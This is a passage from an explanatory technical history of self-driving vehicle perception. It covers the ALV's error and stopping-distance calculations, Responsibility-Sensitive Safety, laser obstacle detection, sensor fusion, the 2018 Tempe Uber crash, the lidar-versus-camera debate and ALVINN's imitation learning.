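| Misalignment of 0.6 degrees between camera and navigation unit | 0.01D | 0.10 m |
| Total | E = 0.02D + 0.3 m | 0.50 m |

Setting E to the limit of 0.5 metres gives D = (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.02 = 10 metres. The path has to last for two processing times, so the speed multiplied by 2T must be less than 10 metres. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, T must be less than 10 ÷ (2 × 1.4), which is about 3.6 seconds. The vision system took 2.4 seconds, so it met this requirement.

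The vision term is the weakest part of the calculation. Lowrie and colleagues called it "extremely hard to model" because it depended on the program, the processor, the camera, the lens and local conditions. They chose a figure by assuming the program could locate road edges to within five pixels. Five pixels is a reasonable allowance for blur and noise, but it does not cover cases where the program mistakes the edge of a ditch for the edge of the road.

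Their paper is also inconsistent about this term. The text gives 0.008D, or 8 centimetres at 10 metres, but the error budget diagram also labels it as 15 centimetres at the same distance. With the larger figure, the maximum path length falls to 7.4 metres and the processing time to about 2.7 seconds. The ALV needed 2.4 seconds for a scene model and roughly another 0.3 seconds to turn it into a path, so it would have had almost no margin left.

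### What 20 km/h required

At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, the same 10-metre path allows a processing time of 10 ÷ (2 × 5.6), or about 0.9 seconds. When the ALV reached that speed in October 1986, its vision system still took just over 2 seconds per image.

The vehicle must therefore have followed longer paths, with larger errors. Two cycles of 2 seconds at 20 km/h require a path of 22 metres, for which the 1985 formula gives an error of 0.74 metres. But the ALV could cover 18 metres between images at top speed, which implies a gap of more than 3 seconds. Turk and colleagues don't explain this longer gap. Two such gaps require a path of 36 metres and give an error of about 1 metre. The vehicle would still have been on the track, but with twice the error that the team had allowed at 5 km/h.

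Turk and colleagues wrote that higher speeds required more frequent scene models, which also had to be longer so that the vehicle had room to stop in an emergency. They were looking for ways to extend the road's edges using its recent course and assumptions about how roads curve. This would have given the vehicle a longer path to steer by, but would not have helped it detect obstacles on the extended stretch.

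The need to stop for obstacles sets a separate limit on speed. In the worst case, an obstacle comes into range just after the sensor takes an image. The vehicle then waits one cycle for the next image and takes another to process it. The table shows the highest speed from which a vehicle could stop within 20 metres, roughly the range of the ALV's laser scanner, assuming it brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

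| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 39 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 34 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 23 km/h |
| 4 seconds (two ALV cycles) | 15 km/h |

On these assumptions, an ALV travelling at 20 km/h would have needed 27 metres to stop, 22 of them because of the delay. This may be one reason the team made its fastest run on a stretch without obstacles.

A vehicle's safe speed therefore depends on how far ahead its sensors can see and how accurately and quickly the system locates what they detect. Halving the ALV's processing time would have cut 11 metres from its stopping distance, while better brakes would have helped very little.

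### Reaction time in current research

Engineers still calculate stopping distance this way. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives the example of a human driver at 30 mph (48 km/h) on dry asphalt. With a 1-second reaction time, the driver needs about 26 metres to stop and covers roughly half of that before the brakes take effect. For an automated vehicle, the study defines reaction time as the time needed to detect and classify an object. Anything that slows perception, including a deliberate attack on it, therefore lengthens the stopping distance.

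*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a program that checks the commands of a neural-network driving system. For several kinds of hazard, the program runs the calculation in reverse, using the measured distance d and the braking rate a to find the highest speed v from which the car could still stop (v² = 2ad). If the car is going faster, the program makes it brake.

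Some benchmarks for perception software now measure the problem the ALV had, driving on an old picture. Most benchmarks compare a program's output with the image it received, however long the program took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) argues that this hides the effect of delay, because the surroundings have changed by the time the program finishes. Its test checks the program's latest output at each moment against the surroundings at that same moment, so a slow but accurate program can score worse than a faster, less accurate one. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to programs that locate objects in three dimensions from camera images.

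Testers can also measure delay from outside the vehicle, without access to its software. One test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) has the automated vehicle follow another car that sets off, cruises and stops. The testers record how long the vehicle takes to start moving, how closely it follows and how much space it leaves when it stops. They treat a small final gap as a sign that the vehicle detected the stop late, though weak braking or a deliberate design choice could also cause it.

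### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal version of these calculations is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) does not cite the ALV work, and the calculations are similar because the physics is the same.

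Their rule for following another car assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes. The minimum safe gap is:

gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and t is the response time. The maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time is a. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car in front at a rate of at most c. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

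Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2.9 metres per second squared, b is 5.9 and c is 9.8. The car behind covers 12.9 metres before it brakes and 59.5 metres while braking. The car in front takes 31.9 metres to stop. The safe gap is 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9, or 40.5 metres. With a response time of 2 seconds, close to the ALV's processing time, the safe gap would be 105 metres.

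If the object ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the formula gives an ordinary stopping distance, 72 metres at the shorter response time. A system that cannot reliably detect a stopped car at that distance is therefore going too fast at 90 km/h.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car behind to brake after the response time until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a similar proof in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.

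*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the original formula compares only where the two cars stop. A car with much better brakes than the car in front could pass that test and still hit the front car while both were slowing down. The original proof assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded when it owned Mobileye, added a term to cover cases where the car behind has the stronger brakes.

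### Reasonable assumptions about other drivers

The result depends heavily on the values chosen for braking. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 90 km/h under various conditions, and these ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. The longest gaps are needed when the following car is on ice and the car ahead has good grip. A car would be useless in ordinary traffic if it always allowed for the worst case, but dangerous on ice if it assumed good grip everywhere.

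Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. If c were infinite, every car would have to treat the car ahead as if it were already stopped. If c is too low, the proof fails whenever someone brakes harder than expected.

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, addressed part of this problem in IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. For a set of traffic situations, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks, for example, whether a model should allow for people jumping into the road at any moment, or only for behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable from experience. The standard does not require developers to use RSS. IEEE lists it as active, with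 an approved amendment from 2025 and a 2024 guide to applying it.

### If perception is wrong

The main objection to such models is that they assume correct measurements. The RSS formula gives the right gap only if the car measures the other vehicle's distance and speed correctly. A proof that the car will brake in time does not help if its sensors miss the obstacle. IEEE's working group puts perception and prediction errors outside the scope of IEEE 2846 and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

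In discussing the objection, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish between a miss, when the system fails to recognise a dangerous situation, and a ghost, when it sees danger that is not there. They aim for less than one accident from such mistakes in a billion hours of driving. They propose using three sensing systems based on different technologies and accepting the majority's answer. If each system makes each kind of mistake once in 100,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, two systems will be wrong together less than once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system over about 100,000 hours instead of testing the combination over a billion.

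This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the systems fail independently. Suppose that in half the cases where one system misses a danger, another misses it too. The combination would then fail about once in 200,000 hours, or 5,000 times as often as the target allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sensibly expect the systems to make different mistakes, since bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They concede that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect objects that aren't there. These reasons suggest that shared failures are few, but don't establish how many there are. Measuring such a rare event directly would take the enormous amount of driving that the method was supposed to avoid.

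Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as dry, flat roads or icy hills. Engineers would prove the car safe within each set, and the car would switch between sets as conditions changed. It might switch to its rules for ice before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it had not detected ice. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right set. A wrong choice between wet and dry roads is easier to define and test for than an error that could take any form, though they admit that the approach can look like "just shuffling uncertainty around".

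*VLM-CASE* (2026) allows for poor perception by adding distance to the RSS gap, with more added at higher speeds and in worse visibility. This is useful in fog, when the system can detect that its view is poor. It would do little about mistakes like those caused by dirt on the ALV's track, where the view was clear but the program still put the road's edge in the wrong place.

A system can also correct for perception errors while driving, using estimates made in advance. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this in simulation on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had broken its safety limits. Their correction kept the car safe in 73% of them and increased journey times by an average of only 2.8%. It failed in the rest, where their advance estimates of the errors did not fully match the system's behaviour.

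## Detecting obstacles with cameras and lasers

The ALV and the Navlab relied mainly on ERIM's laser range scanner to find obstacles. The scanner measured distance directly, while the road-following programs had to estimate it from a camera image and an assumption about the ground.

### How the scanner measured distance

The scanner sent out a laser beam whose strength rose and fell in a regular cycle, then compared the outgoing light with its reflection. The further the light had travelled, the further the reflection lagged behind. Hebert, Kanade and Kweon (1988), in *3-D Vision Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that one full cycle of lag corresponded to a distance of 64 feet (19.5 metres), so:

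distance = 64 feet × (lag ÷ one full cycle)

A lag of a quarter of a cycle could mean 16 feet or 80 feet, because the lag starts again from zero after each full cycle. An object just beyond the scanner's range could therefore appear to be right in front of the vehicle. Turk and Marra wrote that software could usually sort out these cases but needed extra time to do so.

Two moving mirrors swept the beam across a field 80 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. The scanner stored each distance as a whole number from 0 to 255, with each step equal to 3 inches (about 8 centimetres). The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* gives the scanner's rate as two images per second. At 20 km/h the ALV moved 2.8 metres during each sweep, enough to smear the image.

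The direction of the beam and the measured distance D together give a point in space. If θ is the beam's sideways angle and φ its vertical angle, then:

- sideways position = D sin θ
- forward position = D cos φ cos θ
- vertical position = D sin φ cos θ

For example, a reading of 10 metres at 15 degrees below straight ahead corresponds to a point 9.7 metres in front of the scanner and 2.6 metres below it. If the scanner is 2.6 metres above the road, that point is on the road surface.

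The scanner supplied its own light, so its images did not contain the shadows that confused the colour programs, but it had other errors. The beam was a cone about half a degree across, which lit a spot 9 centimetres wide at 10 metres and 17 centimetres wide at 20 metres. Each reading was an average over the spot, and Hebert and colleagues found that the random error grew roughly with the square of the distance. When the spot fell partly on a tree and partly on the hill behind it, the scanner gave a distance between the two, where there was nothing.

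Polished metal caused a more worrying error. It could reflect the beam away from the scanner, which then recorded 255, the same number it used for its maximum distance. A program that read 255 as a distance would treat a shiny object as open space.

### Turning distances into an obstacle map

The planning programs needed data on which parts of the ground to avoid. Martin Marietta's program for the ALV compared each range image with images calculated in advance for ideal ground at several slopes. It grouped the points that lay far from the ideal ground and reported each group as an obstacle. The method was fast because it did little more than subtract one image from another, but it depended on the real ground being close to one of the ideal slopes. According to Hebert and colleagues, it could also miss a steep ridge that was not deep enough to stand out.

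The Navlab's program made a weaker assumption, that the ground was roughly level with the vehicle. It worked in four steps:

1. It divided the ground into a grid of cells 20 centimetres across and assigned each laser point to a cell.
2. It fitted a small surface to the points in each cell.
3. It marked the cell as an obstacle if the surface curved sharply or tilted far from level.
4. It joined neighbouring obstacle cells and drew a polygon around them for the path planner to avoid.

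The fitting in the second step smoothed the data, which reduced noise but could also erase a real obstacle. The Navlab's early obstacle detection was also slow, taking about 5 seconds per image on a Sun workstation. A later version on the ten-processor Warp computer took less than 2 seconds. The van could then drive at 1 metre per second, ten times its speed in Schenley Park, while planning a new path every 4 metres.

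The laser did not reach the ground behind an obstacle, so neither program had any data about it. Hebert and colleagues recorded these "range shadows" separately so that later programs would not fill them in with ground that had not been measured.

Away from roads, shape alone was a poor guide to danger. The National Academies history notes that a dense bush could return a cloud of points and count as an obstacle even though the ALV could push through it. A steep slope could be dangerous even with no object on it. The engineers came to think in terms of "traversability", or whether a given vehicle could cross a given piece of ground at a given speed. Ditches remained a major problem throughout the programme because, from a low angle, the near edge hides most of what is below it.

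### Why a tree was easier to find than flat ground

Thorpe and Kanade found that the scanner could detect an upright obstacle at a greater distance than it could confirm smooth ground, because of the angle at which the beam arrives. As an invented example, suppose the scanner is 2.5 metres above flat ground and its rows of readings are half a degree apart.

| Distance from scanner | Gap between readings on the ground | Gap between readings on a tree trunk |
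|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 11 cm | 5 cm |
| 15 m | 85 cm | 13 cm |

At 15 metres, a rock or hole half a metre long could fall entirely between two rows of laser readings. The readings from the ground were also noisier, because a surface struck at a shallow angle reflects little light back to the scanner. A tree trunk faces the scanner, so it returns a stronger signal and more closely spaced points.

An empty obstacle map could therefore mean that the road was clear, or that the scanner had too few good readings to tell. This matters for safety validation because a high score on a test with upright boxes on a road would show that a system can detect obstacles that suit its sensor, but not that it can recognise safe ground.

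### Using the camera as a lookout

The scanner's short range and slow imaging also limited the ALV's speed. Turk and Marra proposed using the camera to monitor the road far ahead and the laser to measure an obstacle's shape once the vehicle had slowed down.

Their program took two pictures about 350 milliseconds apart and subtracted one from the other. At 20 km/h, the ALV travelled about 2 metres between pictures. Distant road looked much the same in both, so most of it cancelled out, but an obstacle moved a few rows down the image and left a difference. If enough pixels within the road's outline differed, the program reported an obstacle.

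The method was still under development in 1986. It assumed that obstacles looked different from the road, so it could mistake patches of dirt or new tarmac for obstacles and might have missed a grey box on grey pavement. The engineers still preferred it to adding a special sensor such as radar. They described driving by passive sensing, which uses only light already present in the scene, as a long-term goal of the ALV project.

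### The stairs and the ramp

Neither sensor worked on its own at one spot on Carnegie Mellon's campus. A pavement led to concrete stairs, and a concrete bicycle ramp curved around the stairs beside a grassy slope. The Terregator, a desk-sized robot, had to take the ramp.

| Surface | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Grey | Smooth slope |
| Stairs | Grey | Steps |
| Grass | Green | Smooth slope |

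Only the ramp was both grey and smooth, so identifying it required both colour and range data. A program using colour alone could separate the concrete from the grass but not the ramp from the stairs, and one using range alone could pick out the stairs but not the edge between the ramp and the grass.

The researchers combined the two images point by point. They matched each laser reading to a pixel in the camera image, which gave each point red, green and blue values and three coordinates. The program then divided the scene into regions that each had a single colour label and a single surface label, and the ramp formed its own region. In December 1986, the Terregator drove up the ramp and avoided the stairs. Combining data from different sensors is called sensor fusion.

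To match the images, the team first had to measure exactly how the camera and scanner were positioned relative to each other. Their initial estimate was good enough for simple objects but not for the campus, so they refined it with a second calculation. A small error would have assigned the colour of the grass to the edge of the ramp.

The example is limited because the robot's software used a map to predict which objects it would meet, and chose its sensors accordingly. If it predicted only flat pavement, it used colour alone. Thorpe and Kanade do not report what happened at stairs missing from the map, but the robot would presumably have had the same trouble telling them from a ramp by colour alone.

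### Combining readings from different moments

The camera and scanner took their readings at different times, and the vehicle moved in between. Carnegie Mellon handled this with CODGER (Communications Database with Geometric Reasoning), a central database through which the programs for vision, obstacle detection and planning exchanged results. Every result included the time the sensor collected the data and the time the program finished processing it. CODGER also kept a history of the vehicle's position.

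Thorpe and Kanade give an example:

1. The camera takes an image at time 10. The vision program stores its results at time 15, in coordinates based on where the vehicle was at time 10.
2. The scanner collects data at time 12, and its program stores results at time 17.
3. At time 18, a third program retrieves both sets and decides to merge them as of time 12.
4. CODGER uses the position history to convert the camera's results to the vehicle's position at time 12.
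5. The third program stores the merged result at time 23, labelled as a description of time 12.

If these times are in seconds, the Navlab, travelling at 10 cm/s, moved 20 centimetres between readings. A rock 8 metres ahead in the first reading would be 7.8 metres ahead in the second, and without the conversion the program might have recorded two rocks. At its top speed, the ALV would have moved 11 metres in the same time.

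The conversion corrects for the movement of the vehicle but not of other people or objects. A jogger running at 3 metres per second would have covered 6 metres in those two seconds, and the position history does not record that movement.

DARPA's vehicle programme of the 1990s used software called SMARTY, which timestamped each distance reading and updated its obstacle map as the readings arrived, instead of waiting for a whole image. The National Academies history reports that this cut obstacle detection time with the ERIM scanner from about 700 milliseconds to about 100.

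### What the demonstrations left out

By the end of 1986 both vehicles could steer around obstacles in simple settings. DARPA's original plan for that year had specified fixed, flat-sided obstacles about 100 metres apart, so the ALV would rarely have had to consider two at once. When the Navlab had no room to pass, it waited for the obstacle to move, as it did for joggers. Its software also checked the nearest stretch of path separately, in case someone stepped out in front of the van.

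Neither project showed that its vehicle could drive in traffic or predict how other people would move. The Navlab's obstacle program gave the planner a list of obstacle positions, without speeds or directions. At 10 cm/s, the van hardly needed that information, because a jogger could be out of the way long before it arrived. The program also didn't need to distinguish between people, bicycles and trees, since the van would stop for any of them.

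A car at city speeds has to estimate where a pedestrian will be several seconds later, and an error in that estimate can be as dangerous as failing to detect the pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar and lidar. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

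The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in about 29 metres. The software kept changing its classification of her instead of braking.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
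| 5.6 | Vehicle | Started tracking her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted either no movement or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
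| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The changes in classification mattered because the system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, explains that the software reset its tracking each time the classification changed. Each new classification therefore started from a single position, which contains no information about movement. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a program that simply joined up her positions would have shown her heading into the car's lane.

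The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Better sensors would not have fixed this gap in the system's assumptions about other road users.

Uber had also deliberately delayed braking to prevent violent stops for false alarms. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the system slowed it gradually and relied on the operator, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for the final 1.2 seconds would have taken at least 19 mph (30 km/h) off its speed.

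Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber's system did not fully replace.

The safety operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television programme on a phone. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

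The NTSB also blamed Uber for making operator distraction likely. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's limited oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

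After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention and kept the Volvo's safety systems switched on. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. But the engineers had already studied this crash in detail, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

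### Are cameras enough?

Developers still disagree about whether a self-driving car needs lidar. Uber's car had lidar and still killed someone it had detected in good time, but its software misused the lidar data, so that crash alone doesn't justify dismissing lidar.

Tesla relies on cameras. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has never sold a car that uses lidar to drive. The company argues that people drive by sight, that roads, signs and signals are designed for sight, and that a neural network trained on enough video can estimate distance from images. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which gives Tesla far more driving data than a small fleet could collect.

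Researchers showed decades ago that a vehicle can measure distance without a laser. By 1990, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could produce a coarse distance map every two seconds by comparing images from two cameras. In 1992, an Army vehicle used this method to detect obstacles and stop at speeds of up to 10 mph, according to the National Academies history. DARPA's next programme gave priority to passive sensors, and its vehicles used stereo cameras to avoid obstacles.

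In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that adding lidar and radar makes a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras, making it unclear which reading the car should use. He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area that November.

Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, but removing a sensor does not remove the uncertainty. At the Carnegie Mellon stairs, the colour program found one grey surface where the range program found two different shapes. The robot needed that disagreement to tell the ramp from the stairs, and the camera alone would not have revealed it. In Tempe, the changing classifications after the first radar detection all came from lidar data, so disagreement between sensors did not cause the confusion.

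Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar so that one kind of sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. Lidar works in the dark and measures distance directly, radar works better in rain and fog, and cameras can capture signs and traffic lights. Range and speed limited the ALV's scanner but are much less of a problem now, since Waymo's lidar can detect objects hundreds of metres away. Using several kinds of sensor requires more hardware to buy, align and maintain.

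Adding sensors has not solved every obstacle problem for Waymo either. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after some of its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update, which suggests that the sensors may have collected enough data but the software processed it incorrectly.

Direct comparisons of cameras and lidar are scarce. In a video from March 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla and a lidar-equipped car towards a child-sized dummy. In thick artificial fog and in heavy sprayed water, the Tesla hit the dummy and the lidar car stopped. The result is what one would expect of cameras in poor visibility, but Rober staged only a handful of runs and used Tesla's older Autopilot software instead of its more advanced Full Self-Driving. Crash rates on public roads are also hard to compare, partly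 because most Teslas have a human driver supervising.

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs when visibility is poor. It did so after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and can lead to a recall. NHTSA was concerned that the system might fail to detect that its cameras were impaired, or warn the driver too late.

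Low sun had also caused problems for the ALV's camera in 1986. Martin Marietta's engineers could choose when to run their vehicle, but a car sold to the public has to detect such conditions itself, early enough for the driver to take over.

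## Learning to steer from a human driver

The road-following programs described so far depended on rules that engineers had worked out, for example that pavement looks bluer than dirt or that a road has parallel edges. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) had almost no such rules. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained it on road images, each paired with the right steering direction. The network turned an image directly into a steering direction, without building a model of the scene. Engineers now call this an end-to-end design, and they use the term "imitation learning" for training a system to copy an expert's actions.

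### From pixels to a steering angle

A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. ALVINN had three layers of units. The input layer held the image, with one unit per pixel. Each unit in the middle, or hidden, layer multiplied each input by the weight of its connection, added up the results and passed the total through an S-shaped function that kept it within fixed limits. The output units did the same with the hidden units' values.

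Each output unit stood for one steering direction, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. During training, back-propagation compared the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the difference.

The desired output was a smooth hill of values centred on the correct direction. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, calculated the height of the hill at each unit as:

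value = e^(−d²/10)

Here d is the unit's distance from the correct direction, counted in units. If the correct direction lies halfway between two units, both should have a value of 0.98, the next unit on each side 0.80, and the one after that 0.54.

The hill made learning easier because a small shift of the road in the image required only a small change in the output. Pomerleau's (1992) thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, compared it with two simpler schemes. Steering errors were on average 34% larger than with the hill when networks had to switch on one unit and leave the rest off, and 59% larger when the value of a single output unit gave the steering angle.

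To steer, the program found the output unit with the highest value and averaged the positions of the units in the hill around it, giving more weight to higher values. In an invented example, units 14 to 18 have values of 0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted average is 15.9, so the van steers slightly to the left of unit 16's direction. Averaging allowed finer corrections than choosing one of the 30 directions.

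### The first version

The first ALVINN had 1,217 inputs. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes them as a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one unit that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The camera image used only the blue part of the colour signal, which gave the strongest contrast between road and non-road. The network had 29 hidden units and 46 output units, 45 of them for steering.

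Pomerleau thought it would be too difficult to collect real images in enough different conditions, so he wrote a program that drew artificial ones. The program had nearly 200 settings, including the road's width and curvature, the size of shadows and the position of obstacles. He trained the network on 1,200 of these images, presenting the set 40 times. On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time.

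The network then steered the Navlab along 400 metres of wooded path on the campus, at 0.5 metres per second in sunny autumn weather. Carnegie Mellon's colour-based program had driven the same course at twice that speed, but it ran on the faster Warp computer. Pomerleau pointed out that training had taken half an hour, while his colleagues had needed many months to program a system that drove about as well. He did not count the time he spent writing the road generator.

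In the conference version of *ALVINN*, Pomerleau reports that at a fork in the road the network could produce two hills of activation, one for each branch, and the steering then swung between them. The laser made little difference on this path. The van drove just as well when he replaced the laser image with a constant one that showed no obstacles.

If the roads in the artificial training images curved less than the real one, the network had trouble with sharp bends. Producing images of roads with several lanes would have required a far more elaborate generator.

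### Training in under five minutes

Pomerleau solved this problem by training the network while a person drove. The program used the current camera image as the input and the driver's steering direction as the correct answer. He also removed the laser image, the road-brightness unit and most of the hidden units.

| | Trained on simulated roads | Trained by a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,217 | 960 (one 30 by 32 image) |
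| Hidden units | 29 | 5 |
| Output units | 46 | 30 |
| Connections | About 36,600 | About 5,000 |
| Training | 6 hours to draw the images, then 30 to 45 minutes of computing | Under 5 minutes of driving at 4 mph |
| Top speed on the Navlab | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) |

The smaller network could process 25 images per second, while the ALV processed about one every two seconds. That was fast enough for the van to drive at its top speed. Pomerleau gives that speed as 20 mph (32 km/h), slightly higher than the figure in the Navlab team's 1990 report.

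In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports drives of up to half a mile (800 metres) on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drive ended at a dead end or a difficult junction. He trained a separate network for each kind of road because this was more efficient than training a single network for all of them.

ALVINN later reached 55 mph (89 km/h) on a faster vehicle, Navlab II. According to a library catalogue's description of Pomerleau's book *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1993), ALVINN drove 21.2 miles (34 km) without interruption on a highway in traffic. These results are evidence only about steering, because the network had no output for speed or braking. The 1995 trip across the United States used a different program, RALPH.

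### Recovering from errors

A careful driver doesn't show the network how to recover from steering errors. Someone who keeps to the middle of the road produces only images taken from there, paired with the steering needed to stay there. When the network drives, it will sometimes steer slightly wrong and move the van to a position for which it has no examples. Its next steering direction is then more likely to be wrong too, and the van may drift further.

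Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve away from the centre and on again for the recovery, or the network would have learned to swerve. Swerving would also have been dangerous in traffic.

He used software to create the missing examples instead. From each camera image, the program made 14 new images showing roughly what the camera would have recorded from other positions. At first, seven were views from the left and seven from the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. Later versions used random shifts and also rotated the view by up to 6 degrees. The program calculated where each pixel should move by assuming flat ground, as the ALV's engineers had done.

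Each copy also needed a corrected steering direction. The program assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the middle of the road, as far ahead as the van would travel in two to three seconds. It then calculated the curve that would take the van to the same point from its new position. If that point is a distance l ahead, and driving straight on for that distance would leave the van a distance d to one side of it, the radius of the curve is:

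r = (l² + d²) ÷ 2d

Suppose the driver is going straight, the point is 20 metres ahead, and a copy places the van half a metre too far right. The correct response is a gentle left curve with a radius of about 400 metres. If the copy also turns the van 2 degrees to the right, d rises to 1.2 metres and the radius falls to about 170 metres.

Long straight stretches could also make the network lose its ability to handle bends, because it saw only straight road for a while. Pomerleau therefore kept a collection of 200 training images and replaced 15 of them at a time. He tried discarding the images the network handled best, but this tended to keep the driver's mistakes in the collection, since the network never learned to reproduce them. In the end, he chose which images to replace so that left and right turns stayed in balance.

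He tested these methods by training three networks on 150 metres of bicycle path and letting each drive a different 100-metre section at 4 mph.

| Training images | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side of the path | – |
| Camera images and shifted copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Shifted copies and a balanced collection | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

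The training section ended in a long right-hand bend. Pomerleau thought this had biased the first network towards turning right and caused it to fail. Shifted copies of the training images would have reduced that bias as well as teaching the network to recover, so the test does not isolate the effect of learning to recover.

### Compounding errors

This problem is generally called compounding errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a system that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, in situations the expert would reach, may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The chance of a first mistake during the run is about Tε, and that mistake can put the system in unfamiliar situations for up to T further steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a run of 100 steps, the expected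 number of mistakes would be 0.1 if they did not compound, but could be as high as 10 if they did.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the system trains on the recorded examples.
2. The system drives, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the system and starts another round.

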